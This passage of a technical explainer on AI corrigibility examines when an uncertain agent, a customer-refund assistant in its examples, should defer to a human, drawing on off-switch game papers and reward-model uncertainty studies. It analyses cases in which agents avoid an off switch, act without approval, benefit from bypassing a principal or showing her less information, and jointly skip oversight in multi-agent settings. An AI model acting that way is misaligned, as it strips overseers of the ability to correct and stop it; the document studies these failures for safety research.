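| 15 euros (B) | 0.71 | 0.07 |
| 20 euros | 0.99 | 0.004 |
| 30 euros | 1.00 | 0.00000002 |

The variance should rise towards 1 away from the data, but it falls to zero. The assistant now values deferring on B at 0.39 instead of 0.56, so it issues the refund without asking. It is also practically certain that a 30-euro refund is exactly as good as leaving the claim open, although it knows almost nothing about that refund.

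*The Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning* (Ober, Rasmussen and van der Wilk, 2021) describes a variational version that avoids this problem. This version keeps the uncertainty that remains about an act even when the utilities of the inducing points are known. For B, this adds 0.63 to the 0.07 and restores the correct variance of 0.71.

### Measuring the distance between movements or texts

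A robot arm with seven joints, recorded at 50 moments, produces 350 numbers per movement. If two movements differ by only 0.3 length-scales in each number, they are 5.6 length-scales apart in total, and the squared-exponential kernel gives them a correlation of about one in seven million. The agent could then learn almost nothing about one movement from an answer about the other. The builder therefore describes each movement by a few features, such as its speed and direction.

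For texts, the usual features are an *embedding*, a vector that a trained neural network computes from the text. The builder can leave the network unchanged and put a Gaussian process on its embeddings. The agent then has only a few settings to fit, but it relies entirely on the network's embeddings to judge which texts are similar. *Large language models as uncertainty-calibrated optimizers for experimental discovery* (2025) discusses this method for chemistry experiments and warns that the Gaussian process can perform poorly unless inputs with similar outcomes already have similar embeddings.

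The variance is too small when the embedding places very different acts close together. Suppose the messages "Refund the customer 20 euros" and "Refund the customer 200 euros" are 0.2 length-scales apart. If the employee rates the first at 1, the assistant's estimate for the second is 0.78 with a variance of 0.23. The assistant therefore issues the 200-euro refund without asking.

A simpler model makes the utility a weighted sum of the numbers in the embedding z, with a normal prior on the weights. This is a Gaussian process with a linear kernel, and researchers call it a Bayesian last layer. If H⁻¹ is the posterior covariance of the weights, the variance of the advantage is

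s² = (z_x − z_o)ᵀ H⁻¹ (z_x − z_o)

An act with the same embedding as the status quo has s² = 0 from the start, so the agent would never ask about it.

### Deep kernels

A *deep kernel* addresses this problem by training the network together with the Gaussian process. It computes k(g(x), g(x′)), where g is the network, and usually fits the network's weights along with k's settings by maximum marginal likelihood. The network can then learn that the difference between 20 and 200 euros matters to the employee. But the network may have thousands of weights to fit, whereas an ordinary kernel has only a handful of settings.

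Ober and colleagues tested a deep kernel on 200 data points with a single input variable. The fitted curve was jagged, very inaccurate outside the range of the data, and changed with the network's initial weights. The same network without the Gaussian process overfitted less. The deep kernel had given nearly all pairs of points a correlation close to 1.

This makes the variance too small everywhere. If the correlation between a 10-euro and a 2,000-euro refund is 0.99, ten ratings of the small refund leave a variance of only 0.04 for the large one. The assistant is then as confident about the large refund as if the employee had rated it about six times.

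Ober and colleagues attribute the high correlations to fitting the kernel variance and noise as well. Suppose the covariance matrix of the N ratings is aM, where M is fixed. The log-likelihood is then −q/(2a) − (N/2) log a plus terms without a, where q measures how badly the ratings fit M. The best a is q/N, which makes the first term, the measure of fit, always equal −N/2. They conclude that the main way left to raise the likelihood is to shrink the determinant of the covariance matrix, for example by making the points more correlated.

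Wilson, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Response to Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning*, object that the best kernel variance, a, depends on the correlations. Take two noiseless ratings, +1 and −1, with correlation ρ. The best a is 1/(1 − ρ). As ρ approaches 1, a grows without limit, which lowers the likelihood by more than the smaller determinant of the correlation matrix raises it. High correlations therefore do reduce the likelihood when ratings disagree. Wilson and colleagues add that the original argument would apply equally to ordinary kernels, which do not usually end up with very large length-scales.

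The objection is algebraically correct, but the experiment still showed overfitting. A flexible network can put all the refunds the employee liked in one place and all the ones she disliked in another, so disagreements between ratings constrain the network much less than they constrain a single length-scale.

The two papers agree more on remedies. Ober and colleagues found that training on small random batches reduces the overfitting, and that averaging over the network's weights can avoid it. Wilson and colleagues list several ways to train a deep kernel, including training the network first and then freezing it. When the principal has given few answers, freezing the network seems safest, provided the builder checks the embedding for pairs like the 20-euro and 200-euro messages.

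### Robots that learn from demonstrations and comparisons

*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward function from an expert's behaviour. Reward here plays the role of utility. Levine and colleagues assume that the expert takes a path with probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward, so she usually takes good paths but sometimes errs. They model the reward as a Gaussian process over features and learn how much each feature matters.

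The first test used a 32 × 32 grid containing coloured objects. The reward was positive near objects of two particular colours, negative near the first colour alone and zero elsewhere, so no weighted sum of distances to the objects could represent it. The method received between 4 and 128 example paths of eight steps each. With 16 or more, the behaviour it learned was as good as behaviour based on the true reward, and it also worked on new grids.

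The second test was a simulated three-lane highway. The expert drove as fast as possible, except near a police vehicle, where it never exceeded twice the speed of traffic. The method did slightly better than earlier ones on the training roads and much better on new roads. It did about as well with demonstrations by people as with simulated ones.

Levine and colleagues used only the best estimate of the reward. They suggested that later work could use the variance to avoid uncertain situations or to tell the expert where more demonstrations are needed.

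Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, let a robot learn from comparisons instead. The robot shows a person two movements and asks which she prefers. They model her errors with the probit likelihood with choice noise σ, and compute the posterior by Laplace's approximation. They fix the reward at one reference point to 0, because comparisons cannot reveal a constant added to every reward. If the builder chose the status quo as that point, the reward of any other movement would be its advantage.

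The robot picks the comparison with the highest expected information about the reward function. That information is the entropy (unpredictability) of her answer minus its average entropy if the robot already knew the reward. The calculation separates the robot's uncertainty from her errors. In the earlier example of two acts with the same approval probability of 0.81, a question about the act with m = 2 and s² = 4 would provide about 0.38 bits, and one about the act with m = 0.894 and s² = 0 would provide none.

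In a user study, ten people taught a robot arm to play a kind of mini-golf with eight targets. Each person gave the targets different scores from 2 to 9. The robot could vary only the speed and angle of its shot and did not know where the targets were. Each person answered 15 comparisons for each of three methods and 5 more to test the predictions. They then rated each method's best shot from 1 to 9.

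| Method | Correct predictions | Rating of the best shot |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, chosen questions | 74% | 6.9 |
| Gaussian process, random questions | 62% | 5.1 |
| Linear reward, chosen questions | 62% | 3.4 |

Choosing the questions clearly helped. The comparison with the linear model is less informative, because a linear reward cannot favour a target in the middle of the range. In simulations where the true reward was linear, the linear model learned faster, but the Gaussian process eventually caught up.

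The robot used its variance to choose the comparisons but not to decide whether to take the final shot.

### Reward models for language models

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a *reward model* learns to predict their choices, and developers train the language model to write answers that get high rewards. The reward model is usually a language model itself, with a final layer that outputs a number. It corresponds to the agent's model of the principal's utility, but it usually learns from many people rather than one.

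Most reward models output a single number, but some kinds also provide a measure of uncertainty. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026), a survey, distinguishes models that output a distribution of rewards from Bayesian models, which have a posterior over their own weights. The posterior over weights is closer to s² because it describes what the model has yet to learn, whereas a distribution of rewards mostly describes how much people disagree or err.

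Comparisons alone cannot identify both a mean and a variance for each answer's reward. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) therefore adds rough labels such as good, normal and bad for individual answers. A few ratings similarly set the scale for a refund assistant that otherwise learns from comparisons.

The most common way to estimate a reward model's own uncertainty is to train an ensemble, like the five networks that estimated a refund's advantage. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trains ten final layers on top of one frozen language model, which takes only 20,480 trainable weights. The layers' rewards differed substantially, and by more than a constant. But all ten layers use the same embedding, so they share any mistake it causes. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) warns that ensembles cannot fully prevent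 a language model from exploiting errors in its reward model, especially when the members make similar mistakes.

### Does the uncertainty predict errors on new texts?

*RewardUQ* compares four methods: an ensemble of small networks on a frozen language model, an ensemble that also adjusts the language model's layers, dropout (randomly deleting parts of the embedding), and a Bayesian last layer. It trains them on three datasets of 62,000 to 273,000 comparisons and tests them on RewardBench, a separate collection of comparisons with known answers. Its main score rewards confident correct predictions and penalises confident wrong ones.

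The Bayesian last layer scored highest in most settings but fell behind the ensemble of small networks on one dataset. Both methods depend on frozen embeddings and did much better when the language model had already been trained to predict rewards. With a general-purpose language model, the two methods that adjust its weights did better. The score improved less and less as models got larger, which *RewardUQ* attributes to greater overconfidence.

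For the two language models whose calibration the paper examined in detail, the predicted probabilities had calibration errors below 0.1, and the upper and lower bounds had errors below 0.01. The result for the bounds is weaker evidence than it looks, because their error counts only bounds that are too tight, so bounds of 0 and 1 for every comparison would get a perfect score.

Two choices in the calculation would also matter to an agent deciding whether to ask. First, the bounds for a comparison add the uncertainties of the two answers as if none of it cancelled. For the note telling a customer that his claim has arrived, this would give a standard deviation of 20 instead of 0.45. Second, the Bayesian last layer gives every comparison a weight of 1 to save computing time. Under the logistic model of choice, the correct weight is p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability, which is never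 more than 0.25. With many comparisons, the variance before scaling is therefore at most about a quarter of what it should be. The method then multiplies its standard deviations by a constant, which can correct the average error but not the larger error for one-sided comparisons.

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, test an approximate Gaussian process on top of an 8-billion-parameter language model. They limit how far some of the network's layers can stretch distances, to keep the network from distorting them too much. Their model takes both answers at once and predicts the difference in reward, which avoids the problem of adding the two answers' uncertainties.

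The model was trained on 6,766 comparisons and tested on RewardBench and on RM-Bench, a harder collection in which style can mislead the model. Its uncertainty was higher on both than on data from its training source, and its accuracy fell as uncertainty rose. The p-values for this trend were below 10⁻²⁹ on RewardBench's 2,985 comparisons and below 10⁻¹³⁶ on RM-Bench's 11,943, but at these sample sizes, p-values near those limits correspond to rank correlations of only about −0.2. The uncertainty therefore predicts errors on new texts, but only weakly for any single comparison.

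### Passing uncertain comparisons to another judge

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) proposes that an AI judge should seek guidance when it is uncertain, but notes that judges built from general-purpose language models do not automatically have calibrated uncertainty. Few experiments have tested whether a reward model's uncertainty is good enough to decide when to seek guidance. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) uses a Bayesian last layer with about 512 weights to choose which comparisons to ask people about. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) measures prediction error on the half of the test data with the least uncertainty, but does not pass the other half to a person.

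| Study | Use of the uncertainty | Test of deferring |
|---|---|---|
| Levine and colleagues | none | no |
| Bıyık and colleagues | choosing questions | no |
| *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* | choosing questions | no |
| *RewardUQ* | measuring accuracy and calibration | no |
| *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* | selecting test data, training the language model | no |
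| Xu and colleagues | passing comparisons to another judge | yes, but not to a person |

Xu and colleagues send a comparison to DeepSeek-R1, a slower and more capable language model, whenever the reward model's uncertainty is above a threshold. As a control, they send the same number of randomly chosen comparisons. The table gives the accuracy of the combined system, averaged over categories.

| Test set | Share sent to the judge | Chosen by uncertainty | Chosen at random |
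|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% |
| RewardBench | 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% |
| RM-Bench | 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| RM-Bench | 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |

The reward model alone scored 87.3% on RewardBench and 68.0% on RM-Bench, and the judge alone scored 92.3% and 88.1%. The judge took longer on uncertain comparisons, but choosing comparisons for it by uncertainty was still a better use of time than choosing them at random. On RewardBench, choosing by uncertainty reached 89.2% in 245 seconds, while random choice took 361 seconds to reach 88.2%.

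They also used the combined system to train a language model on about 20,000 prompts. On Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended answers, the model won 28.1% of comparisons after training with the reward model alone. When the judge decided about 18% of the training comparisons, the win rate was 29.8% if those comparisons were selected by uncertainty and 28.5% if they were selected at random. These differences are small, and chance probably moves the scores by a point or more, since sending 6% to the judge at random gave a win rate of only 26.5%, lower than with no judge.

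The threshold uses only the reward model's uncertainty, because a judge cannot remove the randomness in people's preferences. This avoids the problem with approval thresholds, which mix that uncertainty with the randomness. But it ignores how far apart the two answers are. If the judge never errs, asking about a comparison with m = 5 and s = 2 gains 0.004, while asking about one with m = 0 and s = 1 gains 0.40. The threshold rule would send the first to the judge before the second.

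The experiment also has no status quo, since the system must always prefer one answer or call a tie. Xu and colleagues suggest that the most uncertain comparisons could go to human annotators instead of the judge. A person might be less accurate than the judge was on RM-Bench, but could still help if she erred on different comparisons from the reward model. For example, in RewardBench's chat category, the reward model alone was right 95.8% of the time and the judge 95.5%, but together they were right 98.3% of the time when 42.5% of all RewardBench comparisons were sent to the judge based on uncertainty.

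## Testing the assumptions about the principal

Held-back ratings and reliability curves test some of the principal's answers against others. They don't show whether her answers reflect what she wants, whether she knows enough to judge a proposal, or whether she has a single utility function. The rule for deferring depends on all three assumptions.

### Ratings with a constant error

A polite employee's constant bias does not average out over many ratings, and it can make a bad refund look good. Suppose one kind of refund is worth −0.5 to her, compared with leaving the claim open, but she adds 1 to every rating of it. Her ratings then average 0.5. With v = 1, a rating-noise variance of 0.25, and ratings at their average value, the posterior develops like this:

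| Ratings | Posterior mean | Posterior standard deviation | Stated probability that the refund is worse than the open claim | Error in posterior standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.19 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 0.49 | 0.16 | 0.0009 | 6.3 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.05 | practically 0 | 20 |

After ten ratings, the assistant calculates that asking her would lose 0.11 per claim when σ = 0.5. But if she is polite only in her ratings, she would refuse 76% of these refunds, and asking would gain 0.38 per claim.

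The bias does harm when it favours the assistant's proposals over leaving things as they are. If she adds the same amount to everything, including the status quo, the bias cancels out of the advantage. It also cancels out when two refunds are compared.

An evaluator can find this bias by having the employee decide some of the claims she has rated. After ten ratings, the assistant predicts that she will approve 75% of these refunds, but she approves only 24%. Ten or twenty decisions are usually enough to reveal a gap that large.

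This test fails if she is also too polite to refuse, because all her answers then fit a principal who really values the refund at +0.5. Choosing the simplest account of her preferences and errors is not enough for the agent to infer what she prefers, as *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) shows.

A Gaussian-process prior with mean zero gives the utility functions ν and −ν the same density. A person with utility ν who always picks the better act makes the same choices as a person with utility −ν who always picks the worse one. The two explanations have the same likelihood after any number of choices and are almost equally complex, so the builder has to assume that the employee usually chooses what she prefers.

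To test that assumption, the evaluator needs evidence from outside the feedback, such as how often the principal reverses refunds at the end of the month, when she sees what they cost. But this evidence helps only if her later judgement is better than her first.

### Errors in the agent's own model

The principal can answer perfectly and still have no influence if the agent misreads her answers. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, gives an example with a sign error. CIRL (cooperative inverse reinforcement learning) is the framework behind the off-switch game. In the example, the principal knows a number θ, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The agent doesn't know θ but can infer it from her orders. A risky act is worth 2 − 52θ to her, and a safe act is worth 1.

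In 90% of cases the agent has the correct formula. In the other 10%, its formula for the risky act is 2 + 52θ. The faulty agent values the risky act at 2 or 54, both more than 1, so it takes it whatever it learns about θ. With probability 0.05, the agent is faulty and θ is 1, so the human gets −50. Even with perfect orders and no other mishaps, her expected payoff is 0.5 × 2 + 0.45 × 1 − 0.05 × 50 = −1.05.

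Adding an off switch that the agent may ignore does not help, because the faulty agent also expects more from carrying on than from shutting down. Carey then tries several repairs:

- The designer hard-codes the agent to shut down on command. The human can then order the safe act followed by a shutdown. She gets 1 from a sound agent and 0 from a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. If the agent can avoid the situations in which she can press the switch, the faulty agent does so, and the expected payoff is negative again.
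- The designer adds a large reward for shutting down. Both the sound and the faulty agent then shut down, and the human gets nothing.
- The designer pays the agent, on shutdown, whatever it expected to earn once it had reached the switch. This works if avoiding the switch costs the agent a little, but fails if avoiding it brings even a slight gain, for example because the agent can put the switch's hardware to another use.

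Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that an agent never loses by deferring to a rational human, but their theorem does not cover these cases because it assumes the agent evaluates the human's payoffs correctly. Carey argues that people most need an off switch when that assumption is false, and that shutdown should depend on one small verified module rather than on an error-free prior and reward function. Benavoli and colleagues' rule that shutdown commands outrank every task is a step in this direction, provided the builder codes it correctly and the agent cannot bypass the switch.

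*Should Robots be Obedient?* proposes a way for an agent to check whether its model of the human is wrong. The agent carries out the human's orders for a fixed number of steps and then tests how well its model predicts them. In Carey's example, the faulty agent expects the human to order the risky act whatever θ is, so a human with θ = 1 would expose the error with her first few orders. Carey objects that a system protected against some modelling errors remains incorrigible with respect to the others.

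### Another model of her mistakes

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) models a human who errs by having her pick the better option with probability p and the worse one with probability 1 − p, instead of using normally distributed choice noise. With only two options, she behaves exactly like a rational person who maximises her utility u with probability p and −u the rest of the time. The off-switch game then becomes a game between rational players, and the agent's belief about U can have any distribution.

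The agent computes the value of deferring from five numbers: the probability that the act is good, the average payoffs of good and bad acts, and her probability of judging each kind correctly. Call an act good if U is at least 0. The value is

P(good) · P(right | good) · E[U | good] + P(bad) · P(wrong | bad) · E[U | bad]

(The theorem as printed has the probability that she is right in the second term. The proof has the correct version.)

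For B, the 15-euro refund, the good cases contribute 0.632 to the average payoff and the bad cases contribute −0.147. If she is right with the same probability p in both, asking is better than acting when p is above 0.632/(0.632 + 0.147) = 0.81. For A, the 10-euro refund, p has to be above 0.99.

Under normally distributed choice noise with σ = 0.5, the employee judges B correctly about 80% of the time. If she instead has a constant probability p = 0.80 of judging any refund correctly, asking about B is worth 0.48, slightly less than the 0.49 from issuing the refund, so the agent issues it. With choice noise, asking is worth 0.56, so the agent asks. The values differ because choice noise makes most of her mistakes fall on refunds where little is at stake, whereas with a constant p she is equally likely to make a mistake whatever the stakes.

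Wängberg and colleagues say that the five numbers are sufficient and allow for any policy the human might follow. This is true only if her chance of error does not depend on the size of U within the good acts or within the bad ones. With choice noise of σ = 0.5, she correctly judges about 83% of the good versions of B and 73% of the bad ones. With these figures, the assistant's formula gives 0.485 rather than 0.558, because it uses average payoffs and does not account for her getting the important cases right more often.

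Benavoli and colleagues object that a person who minimises her own utility is unrealistic. With two options, however, a mistake and a wish for the worse outcome produce the same behaviour, so the constant error rate is the more serious problem. The five-number model does have the one advantage that it can describe an employee who approves too readily. If she is right about 95% of good refunds but only 30% of bad ones, asking about B is worth 0.50, still slightly more than acting. Choice noise cannot describe her because it gives a refund worth 1 and a refund worth −1 the same chance of error.

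Clear-cut claims can show which model fits better. If the advantage is 2 or −2, the model with choice noise of σ = 0.5 predicts mistakes in 0.2% of decisions, and the model with a constant p of 0.80 predicts mistakes in 20%. Over 50 such claims, the evaluator should see almost no mistakes if the first model is right, or about ten if the second is.

### Private information

So far the only limit on the employee's judgment has been her own errors, but the assistant may also know things about a claim that she doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that an agent can then have reason to bypass even a principal who is perfectly rational and shares its goals.

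In their example, a user wants to delete some files. She knows whether her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and the assistant knows whether the code for the job is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it has these payoffs:

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, a user with version 1.0 faces an average payoff of −1 and refuses, while a user with version 2.0 faces an average of 2 and agrees. The expected payoff is 1. If the assistant instead runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the expected payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 5 + 0)/4 = 7/4, the highest possible. Running legacy code without asking prevents the user from stopping a mistake worth −1, but it also prevents her from blocking a success worth 3.

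Garber and colleagues prove that the agent can always defer without loss if its information adds nothing to the principal's, and never needs to defer if her information adds nothing to its own. If the agent can tell her everything it knows, always deferring is again optimal. In the example, the assistant only needs to say "legacy" or "modern" for her to decide correctly in all four cases, which gives an average payoff of 2.

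Giving the user some of the information she lacks can make the assistant ask less often under the best policy. In a variant with three system versions, if the user can see only the first digit of her version number, the best payoff is 1, which the assistant achieves by always asking. If she can see the whole number, the best payoff rises to 4/3, but the assistant must run one of the two kinds of code without asking to achieve it. Extra communication can have the same effect. Garber and colleagues construct games in which allowing the agent one more possible message changes its best policy from always asking to almost never asking.

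The effect arises partly because asking also gives the user information. In the first example, a user who knows the assistant's policy can infer from the question that the code is modern. Many people would not draw that inference, so Garber and colleagues also study a user who ignores what the question implies. Giving this user more information can lower the payoff, so an agent that can choose what she sees could have a reason to show her less.

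Benavoli and colleagues reply that the problem comes from learning the principal's tastes separately from her beliefs. In the earlier example, the refund is worth 5 to the employee if the customer is honest and −15 if not, and she values it at 3 overall. If the assistant's fraud records imply a 0.6 probability of honesty, rather than her 0.9, the same tastes give −3. An assistant that has learned her tastes therefore calculates that blocking the refund is better. One that has learned only her overall value of 3 agrees with her that the refund should be issued, but it makes no use of the fraud records. Benavoli and colleagues accept that the difference in beliefs undermines their guarantees and leave a multi-agent treatment to future work.

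The evaluator can measure the size of the problem by having the employee decide a sample of claims twice, first from her usual screen and then after seeing everything the assistant had on file. If she often changes her mind, the assistant should include more of its evidence when it asks her. The evaluator should also test whether she reads the longer message.

### Whether the agent wants to learn, and what it can learn

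*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives two reasons why an agent that is uncertain about human preferences might still not defer. First, the agent might not value learning, contrary to the premise that it always welcomes free information. Second, even if it values learning, it might not be certain to learn people's actual preferences, contrary to the premise that deferring gives it access to them.

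The first objection seems weakest in the basic game with a principal who never errs. In that game, deferring is at least as good as the alternatives for every value of U, so even an agent with no interest in learning could accept deferring. The objection becomes stronger when the principal errs, or when the agent has to use her answer later.

Suppose the assistant knows only that the employee's σ is either 0.5 or 1. Asking about B is worth 0.56 in the first case and 0.46 in the second, and issuing the refund is worth 0.49 in both. If the assistant gives the two cases equal probability, asking is worth 0.51 on average, so it asks. If it refuses to assign probabilities and judges each option by its worst case, it issues the refund, even though asking carries no penalty.

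An agent that does not update on answers also undervalues them. In the earlier case of a 15-euro claim today and another on Saturday, the penalty for asking was 0.1 and the gain was 0.146, half of it from using the answer on Saturday. An assistant that will forget the answer before Saturday counts only 0.073, which is less than the penalty, so it does not ask.

The builder of a Gaussian-process agent can reply that she chooses its decision rule and updating rule. Benavoli and colleagues make a similar point about sets of probabilities, arguing that an agent can learn with ordinary precise probabilities even when the principal's preferences are imprecise. But they concede that an AI might not use Bayesian updating, or might decide not to update at all, and call this an open issue. The reply is also weaker for a language model trained to ask questions, because nobody has written down its decision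 rule. An evaluator could offer such a model free answers in cases where either answer would change the best act, and count how often it accepts them and acts on them.

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes a limit that supports the second objection. If every act that is best under the principal's true goal is also best under another goal, a single choice by a perfectly rational principal leaves the agent's belief in the true goal below 1.

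For example, suppose the employee cares either only about costs or only about the returns policy, and the assistant considers both equally likely. For one claim, having the product shipped back is the only best act if she cares about costs. If she cares about policy, refusing is equally good, and she picks one of the two at random. Suppose she has the product shipped back. The probability of that choice is 1 if she cares about costs and 1/2 if she cares about policy, so the assistant's belief that she cares about costs rises only from 1/2 to 2/3.

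More claims of this kind would raise the belief to 4/5, then 8/9, and so on. But if the two goals had exactly the same best acts, no number of such claims would tell them apart. The assistant needs claims for which the goals have different best acts. An employee who knows how the assistant learns can help. If she cares about policy, she could choose to refuse, which an employee who cares about costs would never do. The evaluator can list plausible goals for her and check that, for each pair of goals, her past answers include at least one claim that tells them apart.

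### Several utilities in one person

An employee who cares about both costs and policy may be unable to rank two acts. If a refund loses money but the returns policy calls for it, she may see no common scale for weighing cost against policy. Most preference data don't show this, because the collection method requires people to choose. Benavoli and colleagues argue that this requirement makes a rational person appear to make errors.

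In their model, she has two utilities. Let D₁ be the refund's advantage over the status quo for costs, and D₂ its advantage for policy. When she has to choose, she gives costs a weight w and policy a weight 1 − w, and allows the refund if wD₁ + (1 − w)D₂ is positive. Her weight varies from one occasion to the next. Benavoli and colleagues draw it from a Beta distribution, a family of distributions over the numbers from 0 to 1. If w has mean t and a small standard deviation ω, a normal approximation gives

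P(she allows the refund) ≈ Φ( (tD₁ + (1 − t)D₂) / (ω|D₁ − D₂|) )

This has the form of the probit likelihood, but the noise now depends on the act and is largest when the two utilities conflict. Take t = 0.5 and ω = 0.1:

| | D₁ (costs) | D₂ (policy) | Average advantage | She allows it | Prediction with σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund with a conflict | −3 | 4 | 0.5 | 76% | 76% |
| Refund without a conflict | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | practically always | 76% |

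An assistant that assumes the employee has one utility and one noise level fits her choices about the first refund but badly misjudges the second. If it is certain that the first refund is worth 0.5, it treats the 24% of refusals as mistakes and values asking at only 0.38, so it issues the refund without asking. But the refusals are not mistakes, because neither issuing nor refusing the refund is better by both of her standards.

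The remedy is to let the principal answer that she cannot choose. The agent then records a set of acts for each question instead of a single chosen act, and puts a Gaussian-process prior on each of several utilities. In an example with acts numbered from 1 to 9, act 6.8 has utilities of 9.47 and 3.05, and act 2.8 has 7.25 and 1.79. Act 6.8 is better on both, so she chooses it. Act 5.2 has utilities of 9.1 and 8.88. It is worse than act 6.8 on the first utility and better on the second, so she returns both acts. From 100 such choices among 60 acts, the model recovered the two utility curves, up to changes of scale that leave every choice the same.

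In Luce's threshold model, the principal cannot choose between two acts because they are nearly equal, whereas here the acts can differ greatly. To distinguish these cases, an evaluator can have her rate each claim separately for cost and for policy, then present each claim twice. If she reverses herself mostly on claims where the two ratings conflict, a single utility function is not enough to model her preferences.

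With two utilities, every option has two payoffs, and the agent can rule an option out only if another is at least as good on both and better on one. Benavoli and colleagues prove that no other option ever rules out deferring to a rational principal, but this only partly restores the original result. In the refund example where the utilities conflict, acting has payoffs of −3 and 4, and doing nothing has 0 and 0. Deferring also gives 0 and 0, because under their rule the principal keeps the status quo unless the refund is better. No option rules out any other, so the agent may defer, but the result gives it no reason to. Benavoli and colleagues expect that several utilities will be harder to estimate than one and that the extra uncertainty will make the agent defer more often, but they do not prove it. A builder who wants the agent to ask whenever the utilities conflict has to add that rule.

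### Whether she has a reason to lie

An employee who knows her answers train the assistant could try to steer it. Benavoli and colleagues state that the honest message is always best for her in their game, because the agent maximises her payoff and a lie would make it maximise the wrong thing.

Benavoli and colleagues give one exception, for choice noise. The employee in the earlier example stops a good refund because she undervalues it and overvalues the open claim. If she foresees this, the best strategy as she perceives it is to give misleading answers that make the assistant favour the open claim too, even though the refund would be better for her by her true utility. They add that this strategy depends on one particular error and should not benefit her in repeated play, but they leave the proof to future work.

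A second exception requires only that she knows she makes errors, even if she can't foresee any particular one. Suppose a refund is worth 0.2 to her, with σ = 0.5 and the usual prior and rating noise. If she honestly rates it at 0.2, the assistant estimates its value at 0.16 and asks about every such claim until it has learned more. She approves 61% of the time when asked, so each claim is worth 0.12 to her on average. If she rates it at 0.5, the assistant estimates 0.40 and issues the refund without asking, so she gets the full 0.2. When each question also takes her time, she gains even more by exaggerating.

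The exaggeration also raises the Gaussian process's estimates for similar refunds. For a refund one length-scale away, the estimate rises from 0.10 to 0.24, so the assistant may issue a refund she would have wanted to stop. Whether she benefits overall from lying therefore depends on which claims come in.

The builder can remove much of the employee's temptation to exaggerate her ratings by giving her a direct way to say "stop asking me about these". An evaluator can check for exaggeration by collecting some ratings that the employee knows the assistant will never see and comparing them with her usual ones.

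### Several agents

The shop may also use more than one assistant. In *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) study several agents that serve one human. They find that agents that would each defer on their own may not defer as a group.

They first derive a simple threshold for a single agent. If the agent's belief about U is normal with mean m and variance s², and the human follows the logistic curve with error parameter β, deferring is at least as good as the alternatives exactly when

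|m| ≤ s²/(2β)

With β = 0.39, the logistic curve has about the same spread as choice noise with σ = 0.5. The agent then defers for |m| up to 1.28 when s² = 1 and up to 0.26 when s² = 0.2. The limits for normally distributed noise were 1.27 and 0.24, so the decision hardly depends on which of these two curves is used.

Agrawal and colleagues consider two agents that can each act, wait for approval or switch off. They call a group of agents corrigible if two conditions hold. First, all agents waiting is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no agent gains by deviating alone. Second, in every equilibrium, waiting is at least as good for each agent as its other options. When the value of two acts together is the sum of their separate values, the group is corrigible exactly when each agent is corrigible alone. They call this a knife-edge result because it fails in several cases where the values do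 not add up.

Suppose one assistant can refund a customer and another can cancel his replacement order. Each act alone has the same posterior as B, so with σ = 0.5, if either assistant were off, the other would ask before acting. Doing both closes the case, which is worth an extra 2 to the employee. If the second assistant cancels the order without asking, the refund has a mean advantage of 2.49, while waiting for approval is worth 2.48, so the first assistant acts. The same reasoning applies to the second assistant if the first acts without asking, so both acting without approval is an equilibrium.

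In Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025), *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, two agents share a human supervisor who errs with a fixed probability, as in the model of Wängberg and colleagues. When the agents are unsure whether their interests conflict, under some conditions one of them asks for supervision more often as the human becomes less reliable. For a single agent with a fixed posterior, more noise in the human's choices always makes asking less valuable, but a builder cannot assume that this result holds for a group. She has to test the agents together, on cases where the value of one act depends on another.

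### Several principals

An agent with several principals may mistake their disagreement for noise. Suppose two employees take turns on duty, and each rates the same kind of refund ten times. One averages +1 and the other −1. If the assistant pools the ratings, its estimate is 0, and the builder who fits the noise to the data concludes that one employee rates carelessly. The assistant then values asking at only 0.03. But if it serves whoever is on duty, asking is worth 0.42, because each employee nearly always knows what she wants.

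Two employees with one utility each thus look much like one employee with two utilities, but the remedy is easier with two employees. The builder adds the employee's identity as a feature of each answer, and the assistant learns that the first employee wants these refunds and the second does not. An evaluator can tell whether this is needed by computing the average residual for each employee. When both employees are on duty, the shop still has to decide whose utility counts. Disagreement can also give each employee a reason to exaggerate in order to outweigh the other. Benavoli and colleagues leave games with several humans to future work.
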